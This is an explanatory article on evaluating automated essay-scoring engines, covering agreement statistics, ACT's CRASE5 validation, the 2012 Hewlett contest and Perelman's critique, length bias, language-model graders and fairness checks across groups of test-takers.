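A testing organization that scores essays by hand usually starts by choosing sample essays for each score point and having experienced readers agree on their scores. New raters study the samples, then take a qualifying test on other essays with agreed scores. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) covers these steps, along with adding atypical essays to the samples, monitoring raters in real time and invalidating bad ratings. Supervisors also watch for drift, when a rater becomes harsher or more lenient over time. Wood lists periodically giving raters essays with known scores as one of the best practices for catching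 drift.

Even trained raters disagree, as ACT's did on almost a third of the essays in the CRASE5 validation sample. Their scores for ideas and analysis differed by one point in about 1,600 cases, and ACT added the two scores without deciding which rater was right.

Some disagreement is random, because a rater may be tired or may have just read a brilliant essay that makes the next one look dull. Researchers call the average score an essay would get from a very large number of trained raters its true score, and treat each rating as the true score plus some error. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that implies a ceiling on agreement. If two raters' scores correlate at r, one rater's scores correlate with the true scores at √r. The scores of ACT's raters correlate at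 .83 on ideas and analysis, so each rater's scores correlate at about .91 with the true scores. An engine that gave every essay its true score would therefore correlate at only about .91 with Rater 1.

An engine can average out many raters' random errors during training, which is how Project Essay Grade (PEG) agreed with a Praxis judge more closely than another judge did. But averaging only works if the errors are fairly small or there are many training essays. Wood warns that unclear rubrics and careless rater training add noise to the scores and make a reliable model hard to build. In its account of an Australian trial of PEG, published in ACARA's *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing*, Measurement Incorporated also discusses how human scoring limits what the models can achieve, and suggests that later studies also use the average of the raters' scores.

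Errors that raters share, such as giving too much credit for long words, become part of the true score as defined here.

Between 2016 and 2019, ACT's researchers trained CRASE models for 253 combinations of a prompt and a scoring dimension, such as organization. According to Wood, 88 of these combinations had only one human score per essay, so nobody could measure how well human raters agreed on them.

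### Kappa, QWK and SMD

Suppose that a rater and an engine each score 100 essays from 1 to 3, with these invented results:

| | Engine gives 1 | Engine gives 2 | Engine gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater gives 1 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Rater gives 2 | 5 | 45 | 10 | 60 |
| Rater gives 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |

Exact agreement is the sum of the diagonal, 15 + 45 + 10, or 70%. The two scores for each of the other 30 essays differ by one point, so exact plus adjacent agreement is 100%.

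Kappa takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (exact agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement we would expect if we shuffled the engine's scores randomly among the essays. Each scorer gives a 1 to 20% of essays, so both would give a 1 to the same essay 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the time. For 2s the figure is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and for 3s it is 4% again, which makes 44% in all. The observed agreement is 0.70, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or .46.

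Kappa treats a one-point miss and a two-point miss as equally bad. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) squares each gap, so a two-point miss costs four times as much:

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between the scores) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

In the example, 30 of the 100 essays have a gap of one point, so the average squared gap is 0.30. After shuffling, 48% of essays would have a gap of one point and 8% a gap of two, so the average squared gap would be 0.48 + (0.08 × 4), or 0.80. QWK is 1 − 0.30/0.80, or 0.625.

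Neither formula shows whether the engine is harsher than the rater. For that, researchers use the standardized mean difference:

SMD = (engine's average − rater's average) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two variances (squared standard deviations). Both averages in the example are 2, so the SMD is 0. If the engine lowered ten of its 2s to 1s, its average would fall to 1.9, the pooled standard deviation would be 0.67, and the SMD would be −0.15.

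Now suppose an engine gives every essay a 2, regardless of content. Its exact agreement is 60%, its exact plus adjacent agreement is 100% and its SMD is 0. But its kappa and QWK are 0, because it does no better than chance. A vendor that reported only the first three figures would make this engine look accurate.

Even the better engine has a weakness that is visible only in the full table of scores. If the pass mark lies between 2 and 3, the engine's scores and the rater's scores give different pass/fail results for 20 of the 100 students. If it lies between 1 and 2, the results differ for only 10.

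### The usual thresholds

Most vendors and testing programs judge these figures by rules from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. An engine should have:

- a QWK with human scores of at least .70
- a QWK no more than .10 below the QWK between two human raters
- an SMD no larger than .15 in either direction

ACT uses these limits for CRASE and also requires at least 60% exact agreement and 95% exact plus adjacent agreement on its 1–6 scale. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, which covers the state's school tests, lists exact agreement, QWK and SMD as its evaluation metrics.

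Casabianca and colleagues explain that the threshold is .70 because its square is .49, so an engine at that level accounts for roughly half of the variation in the scores, and the rest is error. The limit on loss is for tests whose raters agree very well. If two raters reach .85, an engine at .72 would pass the first rule while being much worse than a second rater. If the raters reach only .61, an engine at .55 would pass the rule on loss but fail the first rule. The SMD limit rules out engines that rank essays well but shift everyone's score up or down.

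These are conventions, and critics have found several weaknesses in them. One is that the meaning of a .70 correlation depends on how well the raters agree with each other. On the ACT, where raters correlate at .83, an engine that correlated at .70 with one rater would correlate at about .77 with the true scores. With raters like Page's teachers in the 1960s, who correlated at .55, the same .70 would mean a correlation of about .94 with the true scores.

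QWK also tends to rise with the number of points on the scale. The CRASE5 report has a clear example, because Wood and colleagues scored the same essays on two scales:

| Ideas and analysis | Exact agreement | Exact plus adjacent | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRASE5 against Rater 1, scale 1–6 | 71.1% | 99.6% | .85 |
| CRASE5 against score of record, scale 2–12 | 56.6% | 92.2% | .91 |

Exact agreement fell by about 15 points while QWK rose. Part of the rise comes from the score of record, which is more reliable than a single rating. Wood and colleagues note that no second set of human scores exists on the longer scale, so nobody knows what level of agreement trained raters would reach on it. They leave stakeholders to decide whether 56.6% exact agreement is good enough.

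ETS holds that there is generally no single acceptable threshold, because the right one depends on the test's design, the use of its scores and the harm a wrong inference could do. That is sound advice, but it leaves the buyer to work out the right threshold.

### CRASE5 against the thresholds

On the whole validation sample, CRASE5 passes easily. These are the results for the four scores it gives:

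| Domain | Exact, two raters | Exact, Rater 1 and CRASE5 | QWK, two raters | QWK, Rater 1 and CRASE5 | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and analysis | 68.0% | 71.1% | .83 | .85 | .05 |
| Development | 68.4% | 72.0% | .83 | .85 | .02 |
| Organization | 68.4% | 71.6% | .83 | .84 | .04 |
| Language use | 68.1% | 69.6% | .81 | .82 | .04 |

CRASE does not always do this well. Wood found that 92% of the 165 earlier models with two human scores per essay met the limit on QWK loss. For exact agreement, 85% met the limit of a 5.125-percentage-point loss, which came from a group of states developing a shared test. Measurement Inc., the owner of Project Essay Grade, writes that it generally uses a model only if it is at least as accurate as multiple raters. Under that stricter rule, 75 of the 165 CRASE models would have failed because their QWK was lower than the raters'.

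The averages for CRASE5 also hide differences between prompts. Wood and colleagues report results for 44 combinations of 11 prompts and four domains. Ten of the SMDs are outside the limit, one QWK is .65 and one exact agreement rate is 57.1%. The table shows the three prompts with failures and the two with the most essays. Each range covers the four domains.

| Prompt | Essays | SMD | Exact agreement | QWK |
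|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00617 | 185 | .22–.27 | 61.6–71.4% | .80–.83 |
| 01019 | 158 | .17–.26 | 60.1–70.3% | .65–.76 |
| 01071 | 105 | .09–.19 | 57.1–62.9% | .72–.77 |
| 00789 | 1,447 | .00–.04 | 69.8–72.7% | .81–.85 |
| 00915 | 1,618 | .12–.15 | 68.9–70.8% | .79–.82 |

Prompt 00617 has good QWKs but bad SMDs. CRASE5 ranked its essays much as the rater did but was consistently harsher or more lenient, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. ACT's scores have a standard deviation of about one point, so the shift is like moving one student in four by a full point. The report gives SMDs without a sign, so a reader cannot tell whether the engine scored higher or lower than the rater. A generic model is prone to this problem because it applies the same cut points to every prompt, including those on which raters are stricter.

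Small samples make some of the failures uncertain. The 57.1% agreement rate comes from 60 matches in 105 essays, and three more matches would have met ACT's standard. If the engine's real rate on that prompt were 62%, a sample of 105 could easily produce 57%. By a rough calculation, the SMDs are uncertain by about .12 either way for 105 essays, .08 for 185 and .03 for 1,618. The largest SMD on prompt 00617, .27, is therefore almost certainly over the limit, while the .17 and .19 on prompt 01071 may not be.

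All four SMDs for prompt 00915 pass, though one is exactly .15. By the same calculation, they are too large to be due to chance with 1,618 essays. These gaps don't show in the overall SMDs of .02 to .05 because the engine had almost no gap on the other large prompt.

Small samples can also make an engine look more accurate than it is. CRASE5 met every limit on the prompt with 69 essays, but its true rate of exact agreement for ideas and analysis could be in the low 60s rather than the 72.5% observed. A buyer should ask for several hundred double-scored essays on any prompt that matters.

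The report does not give the two raters' agreement with each other for each prompt, so readers cannot apply the rule on loss to prompt 01019, where the engine's QWK for language use was .65. That figure would show that the prompt was hard to score if the raters' QWK with each other was .67, or that the engine scored it poorly if theirs was .81, as it was overall. Wood and colleagues suggest assigning a prompt to at least two human raters if the engine's agreement proves too low in live testing. ACT can detect low agreement only if people keep scoring enough essays on each prompt for comparison.

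### The 2012 contest

The makers of all four engines entered a 2012 contest called the Automated Student Assessment Prize, sponsored by the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. Mark Shermis, then a dean at the University of Akron, and the data scientist Ben Hamner concluded from the results that engines could produce scores similar to human scores. The university's press release described "virtually identical levels of accuracy". The finding had immediate practical importance because two groups of states were then planning new tests and considering machine scoring.

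The organizers collected 22,029 state test essays written in response to eight prompts. Nine vendors received 60% of the essays, with scores, to train their engines. The engines then scored a test set of 4,343 essays, between 304 and 601 per prompt. The states had already given each essay an official score, which the study calls the resolved score, but their rules for combining the raters' scores differed.

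These test results come from the tables in Perelman's *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024, first published in 2013). Set 2 had two scores, one for content and style and one for grammar and conventions.

| Essay set | Official score | Exact, two raters | Exact, median engine | QWK, two raters | QWK, median engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sum of two | .64 | .44 | .73 | .78 |
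| 2A | first rater's | .76 | .68 | .80 | .70 |
| 2B | first rater's | .73 | .66 | .76 | .66 |
| 3 | higher of two | .72 | .69 | .77 | .72 |
| 4 | higher of two | .76 | .65 | .85 | .76 |
| 5 | higher of two | .59 | .68 | .74 | .81 |
| 6 | higher of two | .63 | .64 | .74 | .76 |
| 7 | sum of two | .28 | .12 | .72 | .77 |
| 8 | sum of two, sometimes a third reader's | .29 | .16 | .61 | .68 |

On QWK, the median engine beat the raters on five of the nine rows. On exact agreement, it beat them on two.

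### Perelman's critique

Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, argued that the study did not support its conclusion and that Shermis and Hamner should consider retracting it. His main statistical objection was that they compared each human rater with the other rater, but each engine with the official score.

Suppose the 100 essays in the invented example above had two human raters with those results, and the state took the higher score whenever they differed. Fifteen essays would get a 1, 55 a 2 and 30 a 3, for an average of 2.15, although both raters averaged 2. An engine trained on the official scores would learn this higher average, which the raters would not know about. In sets 3 to 6, which used this rule, the raters' averages were 0.12 to 0.18 points below the official averages.

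Comparing an engine with the sum of two raters' scores also raises its correlation, because the sum contains proportionally less random error than either score. On set 1, the median engine correlated at .80 with the sum, while the two raters correlated at .73 with each other. The formula for true scores implies that the engine would have correlated at about .74 with one rater, which nearly eliminates its apparent lead over the raters.

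However, the exact agreement figures for set 1 are biased against the engines. The raters had to match each other on a scale of 1 to 6, while an engine had to match the total exactly on a scale of 2 to 12. Perelman counts the raters' lead of 17 percentage points over the best engine as evidence in the raters' favor, but the CRASE5 results show how much of such a gap can come from the longer scale. The figures for set 7 have the same problem.

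The fairest comparison is on set 2, where the official score was the first rater's, so the engines and the second rater were measured against the same scores. The second rater beat all nine engines on exact agreement, kappa and QWK for both scores in that set. On content and style, the second rater's QWK was .80 and the engines' ranged from .62 to .74. This is good evidence that the engines of 2012 were worse than a trained person, though it comes from a single prompt. Perelman calls the second rater a "read-behind" reader, and if that person could see the first score, the human agreement would be too high.

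Perelman raised other objections:

- **What the essays measured.** States scored sets 3 to 6 for understanding of a reading passage, without judging the writing. Five of the eight sets consisted of paragraphs averaging 99 to 173 words.
- **Missing paragraphs.** The organizers removed all paragraph breaks, so no engine could use them to judge organization.
- **No statistical tests.** With nine engines, nine scores and five measures, the study had 405 results, and some would look impressive by luck.
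- **Weak results.** Of the engines' 81 QWKs, 28 were below .70. Only one of the raters' nine was.

### The reply

Inside Higher Ed reported in March 2013 that Shermis thought Perelman's criticisms mostly did not add up, and that he accused Perelman of sniping from the sidelines. Shermis conceded that he had not run a regression analysis, and said the vendors had let him test their software only on the condition that he not run one. The original paper did not mention this condition. Shermis also said that others could use his work to do further analysis.

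*Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* (Perelman, 2017) reports that the study's team later released the raw test scores for seven of the nine vendors, and that the other two refused although the data were anonymous. Shermis's peer-reviewed 2014 version of the study added a long list of limitations. Shermis also disputed the importance of the objection about official scores.

Perelman has a stake in the argument, but he cites support from inside the industry. He says Bennett and Zhang (2016), in *Validity and Automated Scoring*, reanalyzed the contest and refuted the claim that engines had matched the reliability of human readers. Bennett held a senior research post at ETS, one of the vendors in the contest, so he had no commercial reason to reach that conclusion.

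Shermis's advice was more cautious than the press release. Ohio's Joint Education Oversight Committee (2018) quotes his recommendation that the best engines could be a second reader on high-stakes tests, pending more validity studies, and possibly the first reader on low-stakes ones. The committee also noticed that neither side in the dispute had reported how well people and engines agreed on condition codes, and removing ambiguous essays with such codes could raise the agreement on the rest.

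ACARA, the Australian testing authority, still made the strong version of the claim in 2015, writing that every engine had agreed with human markers better than the markers agreed with each other. Perelman checked this against the weakest engine, MetaMetrics's Lexile Writing Analyser, and found it less accurate than the human markers on every measure for every essay set, except two measures for set 8.

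The contest's engines are now 14 years old, so its results can't be used to rank current ones. They are still a good reason for a buyer reading a vendor's study to check that the engine and the second rater were both measured against the same score, on the same scale.

### Allowing for rater error

Newer measures try to remove the raters' random errors from the comparison. The one that ETS researchers favor is the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, or PRMSE:

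PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between engine score and true score) / (variance of true scores)

A PRMSE of 1 means the engine predicts the true scores perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving every essay the average score. Nobody can observe a true score, but researchers can estimate the PRMSE if some essays have two human ratings.

ACT does not report a PRMSE for CRASE5, but its published figures allow a rough estimate for ideas and analysis:

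1. CRASE5 and Rater 1 differed by one point on 28.5% of essays and by more on 0.4%. If the larger gaps were all two points, the average squared gap is 0.285 + (0.004 × 4), or 0.301.
2. The two raters differed by one point on 31.3% and by more on 0.6%, for an average squared gap of 0.337. Each rater contributes half of this, about 0.169.
3. Subtracting Rater 1's share from the first figure leaves 0.301 − 0.169, or 0.132, as the engine's own squared error.
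4. Rater 1's scores have a variance of about 1.02. Taking away the 0.169 of error leaves about 0.85 for the true scores.
5. The PRMSE is 1 − 0.132/0.85, or about .84.

The same calculation for one human rater gives 1 − 0.169/0.85, or about .80. CRASE5 was therefore slightly closer to the average of many raters than a single trained rater was. This is a stronger argument for the engine than ACT's own comparison of 71.1% with 68.0%, but it applies only to the validation essays and holds only if the raters' errors are random.

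To find out what PRMSE is good enough, Casabianca and colleagues took one question from an English test for schoolchildren, on which the engine had a PRMSE of .986, and deliberately made the engine's scores worse. They then recalculated the results of more than 11,000 students. With the PRMSE down to .46, about 97% of students on the full test were still placed at the same performance level as with a human score on that question. On a shorter test, only 90% were, compared with 99% with the original engine scores.

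Based on this, they suggest not using an engine with a PRMSE below .70 unless other evidence supports it. Between .70 and about .95, they advise weighing how much the engine's score contributes to the total and how a wrong score would affect the student. The question they studied made up at most 8.7% of the points. On the ACT writing test, one essay decides the whole result, so .84 deserves a closer look when CRASE is the only rater.

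PRMSE doesn't replace the older measures. In the experiment, raising all of the engine's scores barely changed the PRMSE until the increase was very large, so a buyer still needs the SMD to detect such shifts. PRMSE also requires enough double-scored essays. Casabianca and colleagues mention a question with a PRMSE of .25 but a QWK of .86 and an SMD of .01, and suggest this means the usual rules don't apply to PRMSE. But those values can't all come from the same scores on the same essays, because a QWK that high implies a PRMSE of at least about .7. Most likely, the estimate of rater error came from a small or unusual group of essays. Vendors that report a PRMSE should say how many essays had two ratings and how they chose them.

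Even a well-estimated PRMSE corrects only for errors that differ between raters, not for a bias they share, such as giving long essays too much credit.

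## Testing whether the score measures more than length

Human raters tend to give longer essays higher scores, so a program that only counts words can agree with them fairly well. Attali and Burstein wrote in their paper on e-rater that scoring by length alone can match raters almost as often as raters match one another, and that such a system is clearly not valid. A vendor's agreement figures therefore mean little until we know how closely a word count would have matched the raters on the same essays.

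### Scoring essays with a word counter

This test takes little work. A researcher can count the words in a few hundred essays that people have scored, then use some of the essays to find the cutoffs that best turn word counts into scores. The researcher then scores the remaining essays with those cutoffs and with the engine, and compares both sets of scores with the human ones.

Anyone with three correlations can do a similar check without the essays. Ben-Simon and Bennett published all three for e-rater: rater with engine (r₁), rater with length (r₂), and engine with length (r₁₂). Squaring r₁ or r₂ gives the share of the variation in the rater's scores that the engine or the word count accounts for. For the two together, the formula is:

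share = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

These are the results for e-rater with its statistical weights:

| Predictor of the first rater's scores | Informative essay | Persuasive essay |
|---|---|---|
| Word count alone | 32% | 44% |
| e-rater | 45% | 52% |
| e-rater and word count together | 45% | 53% |
| Second human rater | 61% | 76% |

E-rater predicted a human rater's scores better than word count did, but not as well as a second rater did. Its gain over word count was a little under half of the second rater's gain on the informative essay, and about a quarter on the persuasive one. Adding word count to e-rater made almost no difference, because this version already included length as a feature.

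In *Beyond Essay Length*, an ETS study of TOEFL essays, Chodorow and Burstein (2004) found that the 1999 version of e-rater accounted for little of the variation in human scores beyond what length could predict. Yet the developers had already removed direct measures of length from the engine because the scoring guide does not mention length (Burstein and Chodorow, *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*). The 2001 version did significantly better, which the researchers attribute to its greater reliance on topical content and on the complexity and diversity of vocabulary.

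In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Perelman cites a 2008 study in which Attali and Powers of ETS found that e-rater's organization and development features tracked length so closely that a word count could replace both.

### Length and language-model graders

The most detailed recent test is *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026), which had 22 language models use a rubric to score argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. The 18 open-weight models, which a school could run on its own computers, scored 1,000 essays. Their agreement with the human scores (QWK) ranged from .27 to .60. Scoring by word count, with cutoffs set on 100 human-scored essays, reached .69 on the rest, higher than all 18 models and just below the .70 that testing programs usually require.

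The four commercial models scored 50 essays. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, reached .75, about the same as two human raters on this collection. But with so few essays, its true figure could be anywhere from .59 to .85, so this result doesn't show that it beats a word count.

Word count predicted the human scores better than the open-weight models did, partly because the models' scores depended less on length than the raters' did. Length correlated at .73 with the human scores and typically at .42 with a model's. The typical model scored the shortest fifth of the essays half a point too high and the longest fifth about three-quarters of a point too low. With length held constant, the models' scores still typically correlated at .36 with the raters', so they reflected more than length.

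Rangel and Davalos then combined the average score of the three best models with the length of the essay, and QWK rose to .76, slightly above the .745 for two human raters. In one of their trials the rule was:

combined score = −6.91 + 0.57 × models' average + 1.39 × log(number of words)

In their example, all three models gave a 610-word essay a 3. The rule gives it 3.68, which falls in the band for a 4, while the human score was 5. By the same rule, an essay half as long with the same three 3s would get a 3, and one of 850 words would get a 5. Doubling the length adds almost a full point, while raising all three model scores by a point adds only 0.57. This grader agrees with raters as well as another rater would, yet it rewards padding. A buyer should ask whether length enters a vendor's calibration step, even when the vendor says that the model itself ignores it.

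Ben-Simon and Bennett had suggested that engines might, in principle, be less prone than people to reward length. These models were, but the result depends on the essays. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* reports a similar result for the same collection, where length correlated at .71 with human scores and .47 with scores from Llama 3.1 70B. On essays by English learners, the order reversed, with correlations of .18 for the raters and .33 for the model. The model's correlation with length was moderate in both cases, while the raters' varied widely. Judging whether an engine rewards length too much therefore requires knowing how much the raters of the same essays rewarded it.

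### What length may be evidence of

The best defense of using length in scoring is that it partly reflects skill. Deane and Quinlan (2010), in *What Automated Analyses of Corpora Can Tell Us About Students' Writing Skills*, draw on research into how people write. Spelling, typing and forming sentences compete with planning and reasoning for the same limited working memory. A student who has to think about spelling has less attention left for ideas, so a student who produces text easily usually writes more and writes better. Developing an idea with reasons and examples also takes more words.

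Perelman replies that length matters mainly because the tests are short. From College Board reports, a 2010 study and his own tests at MIT, he estimates how much of the variation in scores length accounts for:

| Time allowed | Share of variation that length accounts for |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% |
| 1 hour | about 20% |
| 72 hours | 10% or less |

In a study of psychology essays with no time limit and a maximum of 1,250 words, it was 1.7%.

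The decline is consistent with the fluency argument, which also predicts that ease of writing will matter less when there is plenty of time. Part of the decline is also a statistical effect. Perelman points out that assignments outside testing usually come with a word range, and that most students stay within it. When essays are all about the same length, length can't explain much of the variation in their scores.

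The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both accept that a short timed essay largely measures how quickly a student can produce acceptable text. That measure is useful for deciding whether a twelve-year-old needs help with basic writing, but much less useful for choosing among applicants to graduate school.

### The same student on two prompts

Scores from students who write on two prompts provide another kind of evidence. If a score reflects writing ability, students who do well on one prompt should do well on the other. Testing specialists call the correlation between the two scores alternate-form reliability. It is a harder standard to meet than agreement between raters, because variation in a student's own performance from one essay to the next also lowers it.

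Attali and Burstein studied almost 2,000 students in grades 6 to 12 who had each written two essays in Criterion, ETS's practice program. They used e-rater to score the essays with one fixed set of weights. E-rater's scores had a reliability of .59, about the same as the .58 for the average of two human raters. Its scores were more consistent than a single rater's in six of the seven grades.

Neither figure is high. By the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), averaging the scores of two essays would raise consistency from .59 to about .74. Adding a second essay improves consistency far more than replacing human raters with an engine.

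Attali and Burstein also estimated the true-score correlation, which is how closely the engine's and the raters' scores would agree if neither contained any random error. They correlated e-rater's score on one essay with the human score on the student's other essay, so that quirks of a single essay could not inflate the result, and then corrected for unreliability:

true-score correlation = correlation across essays / √(engine's reliability × raters' reliability)

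The correlation between e-rater and human scores, corrected for unreliability, was .97. The two sets of scores had reliabilities of .59 and .58, so the uncorrected correlation was about .57. The researchers concluded that e-rater and human raters measure virtually the same construct.

The figure shows that, over many essays, the two methods would rank these students in nearly the same order, but not that they respond to the same features of the writing. The paper cites a 1979 study of 234 students by Breland and Gaynor, in which a multiple-choice test of English usage had a true-score correlation of .90 with essay scores, although the test required no writing. A word count might also have a high true-score correlation with essay scores, since students who write a lot on one prompt probably write a lot on the next. Attali and Burstein did not report this correlation for length, which is the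 comparison a skeptic would most want.

An engine can even gain consistency across prompts by giving content little weight, because what a student has to say depends on the topic. E-rater's two prompt-vocabulary features, its closest measures of content, had very low reliability across prompts, while most of its other features had reliabilities in the mid-.40s.

### Grades, other tests and teachers' judgments

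Comparing the score with something outside the test avoids part of this problem. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000), in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, had GRE essays from prospective graduate students, along with their college papers, grades and reports of their own writing. The main analysis covered about 900 people who had written one essay of each type. These are some of the correlations:

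| Outside evidence | One reader | Two readers | e-rater | One reader and e-rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College papers, graded by trained essay readers | .31 | .38 | .24 | .33 |
| The same papers, professors' grades | .13 | .16 | .12 | .15 |
| Grades in courses with much writing | .29 | .34 | .27 | .33 |
| Students' comparison of themselves with peers | .24 | .29 | .17 | .25 |
| Writing accomplishments, such as publications | .06 | .07 | .09 | .08 |

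All the correlations are modest, partly because the outside evidence is unreliable. E-rater's correlations were lower than the two readers' on eight of the nine measures in the full table. The gap is widest on the college papers, but trained essay readers graded both those papers and the test, so their shared preferences may explain some of it. The gap nearly disappears when the professors' grades are the standard instead.

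Powers and colleagues suggest that e-rater did worse partly because its scores were less spread out. That can explain only a little of the difference, because stretching a set of scores does not by itself change its correlations. The last column is more useful to a testing program. Adding e-rater to one reader raised the correlation with the college papers from .31 to .33, while adding a second reader raised it to .38. For course grades, adding e-rater helped almost as much as adding a second reader.

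That study used the first e-rater, and the researchers had too few essays per prompt to train it in the usual way, so later versions may do better. Their table has no column for word count, but they warned that a high correlation between an engine's scores and raters' scores might come from "the sharing of largely irrelevant variation", and gave length as a possible example in early engines.

Results for other engines are mixed. Powers and colleagues report that Project Essay Grade's scores on GRE essays correlated at .26 with the verbal section of the test, compared with .33 for human readers' scores. According to Attali and Burstein, a 2001 study by Elliot found that IntelliMetric's scores correlated with a multiple-choice writing test and with teachers' judgments of students' writing about as well as human scores did. On essays that tested knowledge of a subject, scores from a forerunner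 of the Intelligent Essay Assessor, which was built to measure content, correlated at .81 with a short-answer test on the topic, compared with .70 for human readers' scores.

*Automated Essay Scoring and the Search for Valid Writing Assessment*, by Klobucar, Deane and colleagues, reports a 2010 study of first-year students at the New Jersey Institute of Technology. The study used each student's portfolio of the semester's papers as the standard for comparison. Portfolio scores correlated at .39 with e-rater's scores on two timed essays, at .40 with the SAT writing test, and at .43 with an essay that students had 48 hours to write, scored by one person. Each correlation is based on only 56 to 135 students, so these differences are too small to mean anything. But e-rater's scores correlated at only .29 with the 48-hour essay, so the two were measuring rather different things.

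The university also used the engine's scores as an early warning. Of 93 students with low scores, 12 ended the course with a D or an F and 54% got a B or better. Klobucar and colleagues think this suggests the warning was valuable, since instructors could send those students for tutoring. It could also mean that most of the students never needed the help. There was no similar group who got no warning, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

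### What the rubric asks for and the features leave out

Even a score that predicts grades may cover only part of writing. To find the gaps, a reader can set the rubric beside the feature list. This table does it for the top score on the GRE issue essay and the e-rater features that ETS published in 2006:

| Rubric | Nearest features | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Insightful position | None | Whether the position is interesting or even sensible |
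| Compelling reasons | Length of sections, similarity of words to earlier essays | Whether a reason is true and supports the claim |
| Clear organization | Presence of the expected parts | Whether the ideas follow from one another |
| Effective vocabulary, varied sentences | Word length and rarity, style comments | Whether a word fits its sentence |
| Standard written English | Rates of grammar, usage and mechanics errors | Errors the program does not detect |

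The row for standard English also has problems, although it looks the safest. Perelman ran 5,000 words of an essay by the linguist Noam Chomsky through e-rater's grammar modules, which marked 62 errors, all of them false. He also cites a 2014 comparison on 42 papers by English learners. Instructors found 118 missing or unnecessary articles ("a", "an", "the"), while e-rater marked 76, of which 31 were wrong, so it caught at most 45 of the 118.

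People in the industry agree about most of the larger gaps. Perelman quotes senior staff at ETS and Pearson, who said in 2010 that engines are not good at assessing rhetorical voice, the logic of an argument, or whether ideas are well founded. Barkaoui and Woodworth summarize a 2013 analysis by Paul Deane of ETS, who found that engines could not measure the meaningfulness of content, the quality of argument or rhetorical effectiveness, and could measure organization only indirectly. They also cite a finding that content accounted for only 1% to 6% of the variation in Criterion's scores. A trained person can judge these qualities, and ETS lists the ability to judge the quality of an argument and the accuracy of its claims among the advantages of human raters.

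Deane and Quinlan argue that an engine can work despite the gaps because good writers tend to be good at every part of writing. In their account, e-rater measures "knowledge-telling", or setting down what one knows in fluent, correct prose. This skill fairly reliably predicts who can also do "knowledge-transforming", or working out new ideas through writing. The defense is sound for ranking large groups, but it doesn't hold for a student whose skills are uneven, such as one who argues brilliantly in clumsy sentences.

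Those lists of gaps date from before language-model graders. A current language model can point out a false date or a weak inference when asked, so a buyer shouldn't assume either that a 2026 engine ignores content or that its score depends on it. A buyer can test this too by adding a false fact to a good essay, changing nothing else, and rescoring it. If the score depends on content, it should fall.

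### The objections of writing teachers

Many writing teachers object to automated scoring in principle. The fullest statement of what they think a test should cover is the 2011 *Framework for Success in Postsecondary Writing*, from the National Council of Teachers of English, the Council of Writing Program Administrators and the National Writing Project. As Perelman summarizes it, students should learn to consider audience, context and purpose, think critically about information, use several writing strategies, follow the conventions of different genres, and write in various media. In his view, no engine comes close to assessing these abilities.

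Much of this applies equally to the test. A person who reads one 25-minute essay can't see how the student revises, or whether the student can write in another genre. Perelman accepts this, and argues that the timed essay on a general topic has no counterpart in real communication. He prefers portfolios, which cover far more but are harder to score consistently. At the New Jersey Institute of Technology, two readers' weighted kappa was .62 for the overall portfolio score and .47 for critical thinking.

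Writing scholars also object that writing is an act of communication, and that a student whose essay goes to an engine is writing to nobody. If a person scores it too, the student has to satisfy both. This objection concerns what students learn about writing from being tested this way, so better features would not answer it. A paid rater can be persuaded, bored or confused by an argument, unlike an engine that counts features, though defenders can reply that someone who reads hundreds of essays on one prompt is not much of an audience either.

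Some developers have accepted much of the criticism. Perelman quotes a 2013 chapter by Attali, who granted that an engine cannot read an essay and so cannot assess the quality of its argument as a person does. Attali concluded that engines should complement human scoring instead of replacing it, and should aim to measure only part of writing. Under that arrangement, the human rater assesses the qualities that the engine's features miss, which go unassessed when an engine scores alone.

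## Comparing results across groups of test-takers

An engine can match human raters well on average and still score one group too low or too high, because a small group has little effect on the overall figures. Professional testing standards therefore call for developers to check each relevant group separately.

### How the check works

ACT evaluates CRASE5 with a method that ETS developed for tests such as the GRE. For each group, researchers calculate the standardized mean difference (SMD) between the engine's and the raters' scores on the same essays. ETS's limit for a group is 0.10, stricter than the 0.15 it allows for the whole sample. The researchers then check whether, within the group, the engine agrees with a rater about as well as a second rater does. This second check is needed because an engine that scored half of a group's essays a point too high and the other half a point too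 low would still have an SMD of zero.

On ideas and analysis, ACT's raters gave Asian students an average score of 3.9 and Black students 3.1, while the CRASE5 engine's averages were 4.0 and 3.0. Unequal schooling or unfair raters could produce such a difference. The scores alone can't show which did, and neither can the engine's rough agreement with the raters.

Like other comparisons with raters, the check misses any bias that the engine has learned from them, such as taking off points for phrasing common in one group's dialect. When the check finds a gap, it doesn't show whether the engine or the raters are wrong.

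Finding a bias that human raters and the scoring engine share requires outside evidence. ETS's guidelines for the GRE include testing how well the engine's scores predict something other than a rater's score for each group. If students in one group later earn better grades than their essay scores predict, both the raters and the engine may be scoring them too low, although grades can be biased too.

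### ETS's results for the GRE

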